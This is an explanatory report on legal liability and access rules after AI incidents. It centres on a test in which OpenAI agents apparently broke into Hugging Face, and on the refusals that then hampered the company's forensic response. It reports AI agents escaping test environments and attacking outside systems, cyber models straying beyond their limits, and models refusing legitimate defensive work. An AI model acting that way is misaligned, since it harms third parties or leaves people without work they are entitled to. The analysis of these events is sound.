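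The review is good evidence of what the agents did. The reviewers had more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and published a motive for the attack that differed from OpenAI's first account. The review is much weaker evidence that OpenAI took reasonable care, because OpenAI had not agreed to let anyone examine that. According to The Decoder, METR now wants outside experts to lead or check investigations of the worst incidents, and to be able to run the models involved and study their training data.

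### Whether companies act on what evaluators find

Access is of little use to outside evaluators if the developer ignores their results. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, which four researchers published on 18 November 2026, looked for public evidence of how companies responded to outside evaluations. The researchers collected 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026, and extracted 1,120 separate findings.

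Most of these findings did not call for a response from a particular company. The researchers identified 211 that reported a credible safety hazard, as defined by developers' own safety frameworks, in an identifiable model or developer. Of these, 179 met the study's criteria for significant risk. The researchers found no specific and proportionate company response on the public record for 154 of the 179 (86 per cent). They found some uptake in government policy for 40 of the 211 findings, with binding action in only one case.

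The 86 per cent figure may include warnings that companies acted on, because the study counted a response only if the company published a specific measure, such as a new safeguard or a change to the model, and explicitly credited the finding. If a laboratory privately told a developer about a weakness, and the developer fixed it before release without mentioning the laboratory, the study would record no response. Such confidential work may be common, given the agreements described above.

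The researchers limit their conclusion to public evidence, but a third party often has only the public record before a lawsuit. A published warning may also help a claimant even if the developer never answered it, because the developer will find it harder to argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm.

The study recommends formal procedures for access, response, repair and follow-up, modelled on oversight of food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. The critic on LessWrong similarly asked for access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates plane crashes.

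### Safe harbours for uninvited testers

Many useful testers have no testing agreement with the developer. A university researcher who tries to jailbreak a model from an ordinary account may be breaking the usage terms, even if she intends to report her findings. The developer could close her account or sue her. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) argues that this risk discourages research in the public interest, and asks developers to commit to protecting such research from legal action and account suspension.

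The paper proposed two protections for researchers who test in good faith and follow the company's rules for reporting problems. A legal safe harbour is a promise not to sue them, and a technical safe harbour protects them from losing their accounts. Developers might worry that attackers would pose as researchers, so the paper suggested letting trusted independent bodies such as universities vet applicants, or giving suspended researchers a proper appeal.

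*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Longpre and a larger group, covers the next step, reporting the flaws that testers find. Security researchers have long had standard ways to report a software bug and give the company time to fix it before they publish. The paper proposes standard report forms for flaws in AI systems, disclosure programmes with a broad scope and legal protection, and a shared system for passing reports to everyone affected. The shared system matters because a trick that defeats one company's model may work on several others, and their developers would not hear of it if the researcher told only the first company.

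Developers have adopted parts of this. OpenAI widened its legal safe harbour to include research on model vulnerabilities and academic research on model safety after it saw an early draft of the 2024 paper. In 2025, Anthropic offered selected testers up to $25,000 for finding a general method of defeating a set of its safeguards. Paid programmes of this kind usually specify the model and the type of flaw, so they are less useful to researchers who want to study a problem the developer has not asked about.

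A safe harbour also protects the tester only from the company that offers it. The 2024 paper describes its proposal as "indemnifying" research, but a promise not to sue is not an indemnity in the sense used here, because it does not oblige the developer to pay if somebody else sues. If the researcher's experiment sends a model into a hotel's booking system, the hotel can still bring a claim, because under the rule in *Waffle House* it is not bound by other people's contracts.

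A developer also cannot promise researchers that the government will not prosecute them. Since 2022 the US Justice Department has told federal prosecutors not to bring charges under the main federal computer-crime statute over good-faith security research. This policy reassures researchers, but the department can change it, and it does not bind state prosecutors or those in other countries. It may also be unclear whether some experiments, such as those on a model's tendency to deceive, count as security research.

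### When the evaluator's own test harms someone

Authorised evaluators can cause the same kind of damage as developers. Irregular ran the environment from which Anthropic's models got into other companies' systems, and the UK's AI Security Institute was running its own test when agents targeted real people. Evaluators and developers have published little about how their access agreements divide the cost of such damage. METR's accounts of its work for OpenAI explain the terms on confidentiality, scope and redaction, which readers need to judge a report. An injured outsider would want to know about insurance and indemnities.

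Without special rules, ordinary negligence law probably applies to each organisation according to what it controlled. Suppose the laboratory from the travel agency example tests the booking model with its safeguards off, and the model takes down the hotel's website. If the laboratory chose the task and left the network open, the hotel would have an obvious argument that the laboratory was negligent. The developer might share the blame if it supplied the model without safeguards and knew that earlier versions had escaped from similar tests but did not say so. The hotel could sue both, although its loss would still be purely financial.

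The contract between the laboratory and the developer would then determine who bears the cost. Ordinary commercial terms could place it on the evaluator. Under OpenAI's 2025 services agreement, for example, customers had to cover claims about their own applications. A small non-profit that accepted a similar clause for its tests could have to reimburse one of the world's richest companies for an accident involving that company's model. An evaluator with any bargaining power should ask the developer to indemnify it instead, at least for dangers that the developer knew about and did not disclose.

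If a government evaluator runs the test, a claimant faces the further difficulty of suing the state. English law has generally allowed negligence claims against the Crown since 1947. In the United States, the Federal Tort Claims Act allows many claims against the federal government but excludes those based on discretionary functions. A federal laboratory might argue that deciding how realistic to make a test is a policy choice covered by this exclusion. A mistake in setting up the network would be harder to defend on that ground.

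## What defenders could use when they were attacked

A victim has to find out what happened before it can sue anyone. Hugging Face caught the July intrusion partly by using a language model to sort through its security alerts, several of which together pointed to a break-in. The company then had to reconstruct what the intruder had done, but the commercial models it tried first refused to help.

### The refusals and the switch to GLM-5.2

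The intruder left a lot of evidence. Hugging Face later counted 17,600 actions, most of which failed, according to Fortune (2026). Responders still had to check the failures because the successful actions were mixed in with them. Reading every entry at two minutes each would take one person nearly 15 weeks of full-time work.

Hugging Face first sent the material to frontier models through commercial APIs, which let a customer's software use a model on the provider's machines. The material included real attack commands, harmful code and traces of the servers that the intruder had used to control the operation. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests. Hugging Face did not name the providers, but Willison (2026) said in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* that his guess was Anthropic and OpenAI.

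The responders turned to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, and ran it on their own machines. Agents using the model went through the full log of more than 17,000 events. They rebuilt the timeline, worked out which credentials the intruder had touched, and separated real damage from decoy activity. They also extracted technical traces that could help identify the same intruder elsewhere. Hugging Face said this took hours instead of the usual days.

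That comparison shows how much AI helped but not how much the refusals slowed the work, and Hugging Face gave no figure for the time it lost before it switched models. The refusals came during the analysis, so they did not delay detection. The company also had a good substitute model available, and a victim without one might have lost days.

### Why a safeguard confuses defenders with attackers

Suppose a hotel's security firm finds a strange script on the hotel's web server and asks a model what the script does and whether it would have worked. A thief who has bought the same script and cannot get it to run might ask the same question about it. A good answer would help the firm clean up the server and the thief repair the script. The firm can explain that it is investigating a break-in, but the thief can make the same claim.

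Making the safeguard stricter or looser mostly trades one kind of error for another. Suppose a provider receives 10,000 requests containing attack code in a day, 100 of them from attackers. A filter that blocks 95 per cent of the attackers' requests and 10 per cent of the others will stop 95 requests from attackers and 990 legitimate ones. Loosening it would help the defenders but let more attackers through. To do much better, the provider needs information that isn't in the request, above all who is asking.

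On 16 July, Hugging Face complained that the attacker "was bound by no usage policy" while safeguards blocked Hugging Face's own forensic work. It thought at the time that the attacker had used either a jailbroken commercial model or an unrestricted open-weight one. The models turned out to be OpenAI's, running in a test to which the usage terms did not apply.

The company added, "This is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". That caveat seems justified, because the production guardrails that OpenAI had left off would have flagged the attack as unsafe.

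### Getting approved as a defender

Under a *trusted-access* programme, a model refuses vetted defenders less often than it refuses ordinary users. After the breach, some security specialists spoke as if no such programme existed. Diana Kelley, Noma Security's chief information security officer, argued that no frontier provider had a verified route for incident responders, according to SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* (2026).

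OpenAI started a cyber defence programme in February and was expanding it in April to thousands of individual defenders and hundreds of teams, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* reported. Those figures describe the planned expansion, not the number of people admitted. Anthropic also had a free programme in July for users of its Opus and Sonnet models. But defenders had to apply and be approved, which is hard to do during an attack.

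OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its programme after the breach. It announced this on 21 July, after Hugging Face had published its findings. An ordinary victim, whose attacker has no connection with OpenAI, should not expect to be admitted so quickly.

Both developers have since reorganised their programmes. In August, OpenAI split its programme, now called Daybreak, into two tiers (OpenAI, *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows*, 2026). Daybreak Blue covers most defensive work, including incident response, and Daybreak Red offers specialised models for work such as authorised attacks on a client's systems. Anthropic has had three tiers since October. The lowest, Defense Access, covers incident response and malware analysis, according to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*.

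For a company that wants to analyse an attack on its own systems, the choices in early December 2026 compare as follows.

| | Anthropic's Defense Access | OpenAI's Daybreak Blue | Open-weight model on own machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | Approved organisations and individuals on a paid plan | Approved organisations and individuals | Anyone with the equipment and skill |
| Vetting | Identity or business checks, a description of the security work, and security requirements | Identity checks, account security and legal attestations | None |
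| Time to a decision | Target of two days | No stated target | No decision needed, but set-up takes time |
| Who receives the logs | Anthropic, which normally retains data | OpenAI, which does not waive retention by default | Nobody outside |

Anthropic asks individuals for government-issued photo ID and sometimes a live selfie. It asks businesses for their legal name, address and registration number, and they must confirm that they use multi-factor authentication and replace their access keys at least every seven days. The requirements become stricter on 15 December.

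Two days is much shorter than the seven business days Anthropic was targeting earlier in October, but the July intruder moved through several of Hugging Face's internal clusters in one weekend. There may also be more steps after approval. On Anthropic's business products, an administrator usually has to switch on access, and customers who reach its Mythos models through a cloud provider wait about five more business days. A company can avoid most of this delay by applying before it has an emergency.

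The higher tiers take longer. Anthropic aims to decide on Red Team Access in two weeks but is currently slower because of demand. Only organisations can get this tier, each with up to 75 users. Specialized Access, for testing systems such as power grids, allows up to 25 users and requires a review with the US government.

The hotel's security firm has another problem, because Defense Access by default covers only work on an organisation's own systems. The firm needs separate approval to serve clients, and Anthropic's target for that approval is about a week. OpenAI has a partner programme for such work. Its *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) lists firms, including CrowdStrike, IBM and NCC Group, that can use the models on clients' behalf for work such as incident response, without giving the clients access. Hiring one of these firms is probably the most realistic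 route for a hotel, which would have to hire specialists anyway.

Some honest victims will fail the vetting. Anthropic's October criteria include whether it can verify an organisation, whether the organisation's main business fits a programme built for defence, and whether somebody could compel the organisation to give up its access. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes the standards for access to frontier models as fragmented and set ad hoc by the AI labs. A defender can therefore qualify with one company but not another.

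If someone uses the approved credentials of an organisation admitted to the programme in breach of its rules, OpenAI's terms require the organisation to cover what OpenAI owes to outsiders as a result. The usual limits on the organisation's liability do not apply. For example, an employee of the security firm might lend a login to a freelancer, who uses it to break into another hotel. If that hotel wins $300,000 from OpenAI, the security firm owes OpenAI the full amount plus reasonable legal fees.

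### Keeping an open-weight model ready

Hugging Face advised other defenders to vet a capable model and have it ready on their own infrastructure before an incident. Kelley gave similar advice, though she recommended a self-hosted model as a backup, not as a replacement for the providers' safeguards.

Defenders who run their own model can also keep the evidence private. Attack logs can contain working passwords and customers' data, and defenders who use a commercial model send these to another company. Hugging Face pointed out that neither the attacker's data nor the credentials left its environment while it used GLM-5.2.

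The difficulty is the cost of running the model. GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters, according to Forkast. Even compressed to one byte per parameter, it needs about 744 gigabytes of memory, while an ordinary office laptop has 16 or 32. One reader of Hugging Face's disclosure asked whether small organisations without powerful hardware could do the same, and another replied that four "sparks", apparently Nvidia's small desktop AI computers, would be enough. An organisation would still need someone to set up the model, test it on old logs and keep it working. Hugging Face had people with those skills because hosting AI models is its business.

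GLM-5.2 was good enough for the July logs, but the best open-weight models trail the leading commercial ones by some months, and a future attacker may leave evidence that is harder to interpret. A large company would be wise to arrange both trusted access and a model of its own.

### The argument over unequal access

Developers restrict access mainly because attackers would pose as defenders. OpenAI says it does not expect its vetting to prevent every misuse. An attacker could also steal an approved defender's account, which is presumably one reason OpenAI has required individual participants to use hardware security keys since September. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* that the company was especially cautious about releasing Astra after the Hugging Face breach because the model was considerably better at hacking than GPT-5.6 Sol.

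An honest defender can also cause harm if its agent attacks the wrong system, which could put another third party in Hugging Face's position. OpenAI tested this risk by giving models a difficult task surrounded by easy targets that they were not supposed to touch. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* (Riley, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI had been offering to vetted defenders, went outside its limits in 5.51 per cent of runs. Its successor, GPT-6 Cyber, did so in 0.07 per cent of runs, and never in runs with OpenAI's deployment safety instructions. The test made it unusually easy to stray, so the rates in ordinary work may be lower.

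Critics of the restrictions reply that attackers have other options. Forescout, a security company, argues that attackers can switch models or providers when one refuses, while a defender during an incident may have only one realistic way to reach an advanced model. Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research group, uses the term "safety penalty" for the time that defenders lose to refusals and attackers do not. ThreatDown, another security vendor, counted more than 6,000 models on Hugging Face that their makers advertised as "guardrail-free", with 22 million downloads in 30 days. All three companies sell security products, and ThreatDown's count does not show how many downloads went to criminals or how well the models can hack.

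Other defenders had the same problem as Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many were seeing high refusal rates across frontier models. Willison found that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 would not even proofread his article about the breach, and he suspected that restrictions meant to make people safer might be making them less safe.

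There is also evidence that defenders who get access use it well. An early research campaign with GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that its maker, Mozilla, rated as high severity. Mozilla has since fixed many of them. This supports giving powerful models to vetted researchers, but it is much weaker evidence for giving them to everybody, since attackers could use the models to find the same flaws.

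Much of the disagreement is easier to settle if we separate building an attack from investigating one. OpenAI tested how often its models complied with requests for advanced offensive work, such as chaining several exploits together. GPT-5.6 Sol complied with 1.5 per cent of requests under ordinary access and 2.0 per cent under Daybreak Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber complied with 95 per cent. Daybreak Blue removes the separate screening that can block legitimate investigations, but the model's training still leads it to refuse almost all of the offensive requests.

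These figures suggest that OpenAI could admit many more defenders to Daybreak Blue without giving an impostor much help in building an attack, though they do not measure how often the models will analyse logs. The case for keeping Daybreak Red small is stronger. OpenAI seems to be moving in this direction. In November it began extending Astra to more organisations and individual researchers through Daybreak Blue, but at first it limited GPT-6 Cyber to selected Daybreak Red customers.

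Anthropic has also tried giving defenders a model's results without the model itself. In *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), Anthropic argues that direct access poses the greatest risk because a malicious user can try to steer the model. A product that returns only a software patch or a security alert gives such a user much less to misuse. A similar product could accept a hotel's logs and return a timeline and a list of stolen passwords, though the hotel would still have to send its evidence to someone else.

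How long a restriction stays useful depends on how quickly other developers catch up. In April, Anthropic gave a small group early access to its strongest model so they could fix important software before attackers got similar abilities. OpenAI argues in its cybersecurity action plan that such abilities tend to spread quickly, so it is urgent to get defensive tools to more people. If that is right, a slow approval process leaves defenders less time to prepare before attackers catch up.

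### Whether a developer owes anything for a refusal

Hugging Face was a third party to the attack, but it was probably a customer when the safeguards blocked its requests. Its claim over those refusals would therefore depend largely on its contract.

Such a claim looks weak. Anthropic warns that even approved users may be refused help with permitted work. OpenAI can suspend a participant's trusted access whenever it considers this necessary for safety or security, and the programme's terms do not promise to compensate them for losses that follow.

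A negligence claim would not be much easier. English and American courts generally do not hold a stranger liable for failing to help, even if helping would have been simple. They make exceptions, for instance when the defendant created the danger or took on the job of protecting the victim. The second exception might come closer to applying if a developer had approved a company specifically for incident response and the developer's model then refused to help in an emergency, but the warnings in the developer's terms would weaken the company's claim. Another obstacle is that most of the added loss would be purely financial.

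If OpenAI's own model carried out the attack, Hugging Face would not need to prove that OpenAI had a duty to help with the investigation. If it could show that OpenAI was liable for the breach and for this kind of financial loss, it could claim the extra investigation costs as part of the damage, whichever provider had refused to help. OpenAI would struggle to argue that those costs were unforeseeable, because before the breach its help page, *Trusted Access for Cyber*, told approved users what to do if a safeguard blocked a clearly defensive request.

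Requiring developers to assist anyone who reports an attack would be a mistake. They would have to judge emergencies within minutes, and impostors would quickly learn to fake them. A narrower duty to handle applications from verified victims promptly and give them a person to contact would be easier to meet. Ordinary negligence law does not seem to impose this duty, so a legislature would probably have to create it.

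A defendant could also argue that the victim should have had a backup model. Courts usually refuse compensation for losses that a claimant could reasonably have avoided, and they may reduce an award if the claimant's own carelessness contributed to the harm. What counts as reasonable depends on the claimant. It would be harsh to expect a small hotel to maintain a 744-billion-parameter model in case of an AI attack. If the hotel's investigator charges $2,000 a day and a model's refusals turn two days' work into five, the hotel should not lose its claim to the extra $6,000 just because it had no computers that could run a backup model.

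Security firms that sell incident response have had public warning since July that commercial models may refuse to read attack logs. A firm that still relies on a single commercial model, without approved access or an alternative, may have to explain that choice to its clients.

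## The case for leaving responsibility where contracts put it

When a customer's use of a model harms an outsider, the developer's contract usually makes the customer pay. Supporters of this arrangement accept that the injured outsider can still sue the developer, since other people's contracts do not bind the outsider. They argue that courts and legislatures should respect the agreed division of losses and hesitate before making a developer pay for what its customers do.

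### Why the customer should pay

The travel agency knows which websites its assistant visits and how often it retries a failed booking. It can limit the assistant to one attempt a minute or have an employee check unusual orders. The developer sells the same model to hospitals, schools and game studios, and knows little about how each customer has connected it to other software. The agency can therefore protect the hotel more cheaply than the developer.

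Customers can also price the risk of their own agents. Suppose a developer has 1,000 business customers, and ten of them run agents that cause outsiders an average of $100,000 of damage per customer each year. If the developer pays for all of it and spreads the $1 million evenly across its prices, each customer pays $1,000. The 990 harmless customers pay $990,000 for damage they didn't cause, and the ten risky ones have little reason to change. If each customer answers for its own damage, those ten will buy insurance, add safeguards or give up the product. The developer could charge by risk instead, but it would have to find out what every customer was doing.

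Customers have also promised to follow rules. Under the May 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement, a business may not use the service unlawfully or in a way that violates outsiders' rights, and it is responsible for what its users do through its application. A business that breaks this promise has a poor case for making the developer pay for the resulting harm.

Supporters add that wider liability would make models less useful. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), a law firm's commentary, warns that treating every AI-generated answer as the provider's own statement could encourage overly restrictive moderation. Hugging Face's responders have already had requests refused out of excessive caution, and a developer that had to pay for every misuse would probably refuse more requests like theirs.

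These are good reasons to let the developer and the agency divide losses as they please, but weaker reasons for the hotel to accept the result. The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that people who can bargain easily will tend to reach an efficient arrangement whoever is initially liable. But a hotel cannot negotiate with every company whose agent might visit its website, so the developer and the agency can ignore its losses unless the law makes one of them pay. Under the contract view, the hotel is compensated only if tort law holds the agency liable and the agency has the money to pay.

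### What OpenAI's contracts provide

The table compares OpenAI's terms for businesses with those for individuals. The business agreement took effect on 31 May 2025, according to *New OpenAI Services Agreement* (2025), a post on the company's developer forum.

| | Business agreement, May 2025 | Consumer terms, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Promise about quality | The service will broadly match its documentation; otherwise "as is" | None; "as is" |
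| Most OpenAI will pay the other side | Fees from the previous 12 months, with exceptions | Payments from the previous 12 months or $100, whichever is greater |
| Outside claims OpenAI covers | Intellectual property claims | None |
| Outside claims the other side covers | Claims related to its application, its content or use in breach of the agreement | None for individuals; for organisations, claims related to their use |
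| Sanctions | Suspension, or termination if a serious breach continues for 30 days after notice | Suspension or deletion of the account, with an appeal |

A newer OpenAI business agreement has applied since 1 January 2026. It keeps the 12-month cap, compulsory arbitration and an indemnity for intellectual property claims, according to a machine-written summary in *OpenAI Business Terms* on ConductAtlas, an online tracker of company terms.

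The two indemnities are very unequal. OpenAI's covers one subject, and OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, list six exceptions to its cover for a model's output. For example, the company need not pay if the customer ignored a relevant safety feature, modified the output or combined it with another company's product. Beta features have no indemnity. The agency's indemnity covers claims on almost any subject, such as a crashed website, a false accusation against a hotelier or a leaked passport number. OpenAI's indemnity would not help the agency with any of these.

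The cap applies to both sides but is likely to protect OpenAI more than the agency. Suppose the agency paid OpenAI $60,000 last year, and a fault in the service forces the agency to refund $500,000 to travellers. Unless OpenAI was grossly negligent or acted deliberately, the agency can recover at most $60,000, and possibly nothing if the refunds count as an indirect loss. If the hotel instead sues OpenAI over the agency's assistant and wins $500,000, the agency owes OpenAI the full amount plus reasonable legal fees, because the cap does not apply to indemnities. The same exception would help the agency in a copyright case, but its assistant is more likely to give a hotel cause for complaint than to infringe a copyright.

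The agency might dispute the bill if OpenAI's own carelessness contributed to the crash. The 2025 clause makes no exception for this, but courts often require clear wording before they make one company pay for another's negligence.

Other developers have made similarly narrow promises to their business customers. Google announced indemnities in October 2023 for intellectual property claims over its training data and its models' output, and Anthropic's commercial terms have included one since January 2024. Meta's April 2025 licence for Llama 4, an open-weight model, instead requires users to indemnify Meta against any outside claim related to their use or distribution of the model, and offers them no indemnity.

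OpenAI's November terms also make users responsible for what an agent does on their behalf and require them to give it clear instructions, suitable limits and enough oversight. This is fair if Anna tells an agent to try 500 hotels at once. It is harder to defend if she asks for one room and the agent breaks into the booking system, because she had no reason to expect a break-in and so could not have supervised it.

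The sanctions do little for someone already harmed. OpenAI can suspend Anna's account if her use could harm anyone, which may protect other hotels. After suspending a business customer, it is also allowed to share information about abusive content where reasonably necessary to protect a third party. But the agreement does not require OpenAI to tell the hotel anything, and suspending the account does not compensate the hotel for its lost weekend.

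### How clear the rules on use are

Customers need to know the rules if they are to answer for breaking them. Davidson, Burnat and colleagues (2026), in *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms*, compared the terms that Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI had in force in November 2025. They listed each clause of Anthropic's terms, the most extensive, in a table. They then checked the other four companies' terms against it, added any clauses Anthropic's lacked and sorted them all into 15 categories.

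Anthropic had rules in all 15 categories, OpenAI in 13, Google in 10, DeepSeek in eight and xAI in seven. All five companies banned illegal activity, incitement to violence, endangering children and abuse of their platforms. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek had rules that the researchers classed as a specific ban on compromising computer systems, the category closest to the attack on Hugging Face. A missing category does not mean the conduct is allowed, because a Google customer who hacked a hotel would still break the rule against illegal activity. The researchers took their categories from Anthropic's and OpenAI's terms, which probably partly explains why those two companies covered the most categories.

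The paper's criticism of vague terms is more useful. Google's rules were scattered across several documents, and the researchers found it hard to work out which applied to Gemini. OpenAI required its approval for national security and intelligence uses, but the researchers found no direct link for requesting it. A university team studying online extremism might therefore be unsure whether it was breaking the terms. The researchers propose a standard addendum that would expressly permit genuine research with ethical oversight.

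Developers also advertise uses that their terms discourage. OpenAI's service terms state that its products are not intended for diagnosing or treating any health condition. In January 2026 the company launched ChatGPT Health and reported that more than 230 million people a week were asking ChatGPT about health and wellness. Davidson and colleagues describe this as "somewhat at odds" with the terms. The two positions may be consistent, since people can ask about diet without seeking a diagnosis. Even so, a company that knows this much about how people use its product will struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen a medical question.

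The rules also help outsiders only if the developer enforces them. The paper cites a count of at least 20,000 images that people made with xAI's Grok from 25 December 2025 in a wave of requests to undress women and children. Users appear to have reported the problem, rather than the company finding it through its own checks. The images of children broke xAI's terms, but the researchers found no term that specifically covered sexual images of adults made without their consent. Even if such a term had existed, a woman in one of those pictures, who may never have used Grok, could not have enforced it. Her protection depended on what xAI chose to ban and how quickly it acted.

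The researchers conclude that companies use their terms to shift accountability onto users. Their evidence supports this as a description of what the terms say, but they studied no lawsuits, so they could not show how often companies succeed.

### A $10 million loss

Suppose a user with $50,000 in assets gets round a model's safeguards and uses it to wreck a logistics company's systems, and the company loses $10 million. A court finds the user 70 per cent at fault and the developer 30 per cent, because the developer had ignored reports of the same trick.

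| | Each pays only its share | Either can have to pay everything |
|---|---|---|
| Developer pays | $3 million | $9.95 million |
| User pays | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Victim recovers | $3.05 million | $10 million |
| Victim's remaining loss | $6.95 million | None |

Lawyers call the first rule several liability and the second joint and several liability. English law generally follows the second where two wrongdoers cause the same damage. American states vary, and some mix the two. California, for instance, keeps joint liability for economic losses but not for pain and suffering.

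Under the second rule, the developer has paid $6.95 million more than its share. It can try to recover this from the user, and a business customer's indemnity might entitle it to even more. But the user has already paid out his $50,000, so the claim is worth almost nothing. If he was an individual on OpenAI's consumer terms, he gave no indemnity, and the developer would have to rely on any right to contribution under the general law.

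The indemnity works much better if the user is a business with $20 million in the bank. The victim then recovers in full under either rule, and the developer can recover much or all of what it paid from the user. Contracts allocate losses well between companies that can afford to pay, which is probably why large businesses are content to rely on contracts.

Supporters of the contract view would choose the first rule when the user is insolvent, since the developer then pays only for its own fault. But somebody has to bear the other $6.95 million. The developer accepted the user as a customer and could have checked his identity, asked for proof of insurance or limited what he could do, while the logistics company had no such chance. That seems a good reason to make the developer bear the risk that the user can't pay, though only once a court has found the developer at fault. Without that condition,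 the same reasoning would make a car dealer pay for the accidents of every uninsured driver it sold a car to.

### A broken rule as a defence

OpenAI has relied on its terms in court. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT, sued the company in California. OpenAI replied in November that ChatGPT had not caused his death and that his misuse of it had contributed. The company cited its rules on parental permission for users under 18, bypassing safeguards and self-harm, as well as the clause under which people use the model's output at their own risk.

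One way OpenAI can use a defence like this is to treat the terms as a contract in which the user gave up certain claims. That is difficult with a 16-year-old, because California law generally lets minors cancel their contracts. His parents also have claims for their own loss, separate from any he could have brought.

OpenAI can also use the terms as evidence that he misused the product. This argument does not depend on a valid contract, since a court can reduce or reject a claim if the user behaved in a way the maker could not reasonably have expected. But a written ban is awkward evidence that the misuse was unexpected, because a company that forbids people to bypass its safeguards presumably expects some of them to try, and one that requires parental permission knows that teenagers will sign up. The ban would help OpenAI more if the company could show that it had enforced the ban.

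A third party is in a stronger position than the user's family on this point. If Anna breaks the terms to attack a hotel, nobody can blame the hotel for her breach. The developer may still argue that her misconduct, rather than its own carelessness, caused the damage. This is the main dispute in suits by victims of users.

Consumer law limits these clauses further. OpenAI's consumer terms restrict its liability only as far as local law allows. California law, which governs them, does not let a company contract out of responsibility for its own fraud or wilful injury. Residents of the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK have separate terms, OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use*. Under the UK's Consumer Rights Act 2015, a business cannot exclude liability to a consumer for death or injury caused by its negligence. A 1993 European directive makes unfair standard terms non-binding on consumers,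 and the newer product liability directive bars contracts from limiting claims made under it.

These laws don't always hold people to the terms they accepted. Under the terms, a user paying $20 a month for ChatGPT can recover at most $240 and has no realistic chance of negotiating a higher cap. An airline with a legal department can negotiate price and risk much more easily.

### Google and the Munich publishers

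A German case tested a similar defence against people who had not accepted any terms of use. In January 2026, someone searched Google for a Munich publishing house together with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested. The AI Overview, the summary that Google shows above its search results, described the publisher as known for dubious business practices.

The summary linked the publisher and its subsidiary to unconnected firms. According to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* (2026), the summary's first source was a law firm's article that mentioned neither publisher. The publishers complained by email on 2 February. Google replied that it could not process the complaint and sent them to an online form. They filled it in, but a similar summary appeared eight days later.

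On 28 May, the Munich regional court, LG München I (2026), ordered Google not to repeat most of the statements, with fines of up to €250,000 for each breach. German courts usually hold a search engine responsible for other people's pages only after someone has notified it of an obvious violation. The Munich judges treated the summary as Google's own statement because the summary had its own wording and structure and made claims that none of the linked pages contained. Google had also introduced the system and alone controlled its algorithms.

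Google's lawyers argued that sensible users know not to trust AI blindly and can follow the links. The judges replied that the chance to check a statement does not normally excuse the person who made it. They added that the feature would lose much of its value if everyone had to check every link. OpenAI's consumer terms likewise tell users to check the accuracy of its models' output. Such a clause may weaken the claim of a reader who relied on a false answer. The publishers, however, were the subject of the answer rather than its readers, and they had no chance to check it before others saw it.

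The court was also concerned that the publishers would have nobody else to sue, because the websites the summary drew on had not made the false statements. If Google only had to act on obvious falsehoods, victims of less obvious ones would have no adequate remedy. A company that an unreleased model breaks into during a test is in much the same position, since no user or customer took part whom it could sue instead.

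The ruling is less useful to someone seeking compensation. It is an interim order to stop, which under German law does not require proof of fault, and the court awarded no damages. Google had also built the system and offered it to the public itself. If a travel website had instead used Google's model to write hotel summaries, a supporter of the contract view could accept the Munich reasoning and still argue that the website should answer for the summaries.

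Bruce Schneier, a security expert, comes close to this position in *AI and Liability* (2026), although he criticises companies that blame their AI. He argues that the law should treat an AI agent as the agent of whoever deploys it. He cites a Canadian case in which Air Canada argued that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but had to honour a discount the chatbot had promised a passenger. Under his rule, the travel agency would answer for its booking assistant, and OpenAI's contract also puts the cost on the agency. His rule does not settle whether the developer should share the liability.

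Schneier also gives a figure of about 16,000 mistaken summaries a second, if a tenth of AI Overviews contain a mistake and Google handles five trillion searches a year. That assumes every search produces a summary, so the true number must be lower. At 16,000 a second, if one mistake in a million harmed somebody's reputation, there would be about 1,400 victims a day. Supporters of the contract view would call liability for that many people an impossible burden. Schneier thinks that forcing Google to make such errors extremely rare would be a good outcome.

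German courts have not settled whether search companies are liable for their AI summaries. On 1 June a Berlin court refused to treat such summaries as the search company's own commercial statements in a trademark and unfair-competition case, because users understand that the summaries draw on other websites, Grünecker reports. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, sees rulings from Munich, Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm converging towards liability, but does not mention Berlin. The Frankfurt court accepted liability only in principle and dismissed the claim because the summary was not false. The Hamm court allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, which could give lower courts clearer guidance. Google said on 12 June that it would appeal against the Munich ruling (Foo, 2026, *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable for AI-generated false claims*).

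### A test has no customer

The case for relying on contracts is weakest when a developer tests its own model. In July, no customer understood the use better than OpenAI, which had chosen the tasks, the safeguards and the network. Nobody had promised OpenAI to follow any rules or agreed to cover claims by outsiders. The developer of a general-purpose model may be unable to foresee what thousands of businesses will do with it, but OpenAI had to consider only one use, which it had designed itself.

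OpenAI's own terms suggest a standard for the test. Hugging Face could argue that if people who run OpenAI's agents must set suitable limits and provide oversight that matches the possible consequences, OpenAI should do the same when it runs them. A court would not have to apply a standard from a customer contract to OpenAI's research, but the company would find it hard to call its own standard unreasonable.

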